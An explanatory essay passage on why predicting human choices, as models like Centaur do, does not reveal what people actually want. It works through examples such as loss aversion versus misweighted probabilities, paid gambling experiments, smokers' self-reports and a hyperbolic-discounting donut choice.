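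Centaur can still help researchers find better theories. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule did not. They found that people sometimes followed the most reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that allowed for this fitted the data as well as Centaur did. More recently, researchers have had language models write such rules as computer code. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes one such system, GeCCo, whose models matched or exceeded Centaur.

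### Why these tests don't measure reward inference

In the gambling studies, participants see the payoffs on the screen. Many of the experiments in Centaur's training data also give participants a goal, such as to "win as many points as possible". In the 2024 preprint *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition*, the rival model of choices between earlier and later payments combines hyperbolic discounting with the Boltzmann rule. The experimenter already knows the amount and delay of each payment, so only k and β need to be fitted. In inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the value of each option is the main unknown.

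Studies of gambling do infer something about wants when they estimate how much people value each payoff. But the researchers check these values only by predicting more choices, which can't always separate a preference from a bias. Suppose one person dislikes losing money twice as much as they like winning it. Another cares equally about gains and losses but mistakenly gives the chance of losing twice the weight it deserves. For an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, both calculate

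0.5 × 150 − 2 × 0.5 × 100 = −25

and refuse. They will make the same choices for every other bet too, because doubling the value of a loss has the same effect as doubling its weight. An assistant should help the first person avoid the bet. The second person would value it at +25 without the mistake, so the assistant should encourage them to take it. A model can predict both people perfectly without telling the assistant which of them it is helping.

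### Nothing independent to check against

Chan and colleagues imagine an experiment that collects pairs of behaviours and reward functions from real people, then tests whether a method can predict the reward functions from the behaviours. The experimenters would have to infer the reward functions from other behaviour or from what people said. If they had the wrong theory of the errors in that evidence, the test would not reveal the mistake.

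Suppose researchers ask smokers whether they want to quit, and 80% of the answers are accurate. A method that correctly inferred every smoker's wishes would match 80% of the answers, while a method that reproduced every mistake would match all of them. If the researchers chose the method that matched more answers, they would choose the worse one.

Chan and colleagues also point out that real people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered, and that an experimenter can't choose which biases a participant has.

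### What could stand in for the true reward

Experimenters can assign goals to participants and check whether a method recovers those goals, as they did in the colour games and the maze with gems. This check works only if participants adopt the assigned goal and have no others that matter. People plausibly make the same errors in planning a route whether the goal is assigned or their own. It is less plausible that they respond to temptation the same way in both cases, because telling someone that an imaginary cigarette will lose them five points doesn't make them crave it.

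Payment gives participants a reason to adopt the goal, but the researcher must know what the payment rewards. Bourgin and colleagues paid $0.75 for 20 problems, plus 10% of the winnings from one randomly selected result. If better choices raised average winnings by $5, the expected bonus would rise by only $0.50, so someone who wanted to finish quickly might sensibly guess.

Participants also couldn't lose money, because a negative result meant a bonus of zero. An even chance of winning or losing $100 could therefore add either $10 or nothing to the bonus. Someone who cared only about the bonus should prefer this gamble to a certain $0, although the two have the same average payoff on the screen. So even in a paid experiment, the displayed payoffs may not be the true reward.

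Self-reports can cover wants that no experimenter could assign, such as the wish to quit smoking. Researchers could ask people when they are calm, well informed and away from temptation, then ask again in different words. This should remove some errors, but researchers would still have to trust the answers and assume that people's calm judgement should count for more than what they want in the moment. A smoker who says in the morning that they want to quit and in the evening that they don't may have made a mistake in the evening, or may have changed their mind.

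Human judges can help when the person is unavailable or unreliable. But, as with the judges in Evans and colleagues' experiments, their agreement with a method supports it only if they don't share its mistakes. Several sources of evidence would be more convincing than one if their errors have different causes. A smoker's stated wish to quit and a friend's opinion are hardly independent if the friend is repeating what the smoker said.

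Predictions can provide better evidence if researchers test them where the suspected bias should disappear. In the donut example, researchers could ask the person to commit to one of the meals 100 steps before reaching the second donut shop. The café would then be 102 steps away and the donut 100, so a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 would choose the café if

café / 103 > donut / 101

which requires it to be worth only about 1.02 donuts. The hyperbolic model, which values the café at 2 donuts or more, therefore predicts the café, while the standard Boltzmann model predicts the donut.

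If the person chose the café, the Boltzmann model's inference would look much less plausible. But a flexible network trained on both kinds of choice could predict that the person picks the café when choosing in advance and the donut when standing at the door, and its predictions still wouldn't show which one an assistant should help the person get. Researchers would still have to assume that the advance choice is less mistaken to use it as evidence of what the person really wants.
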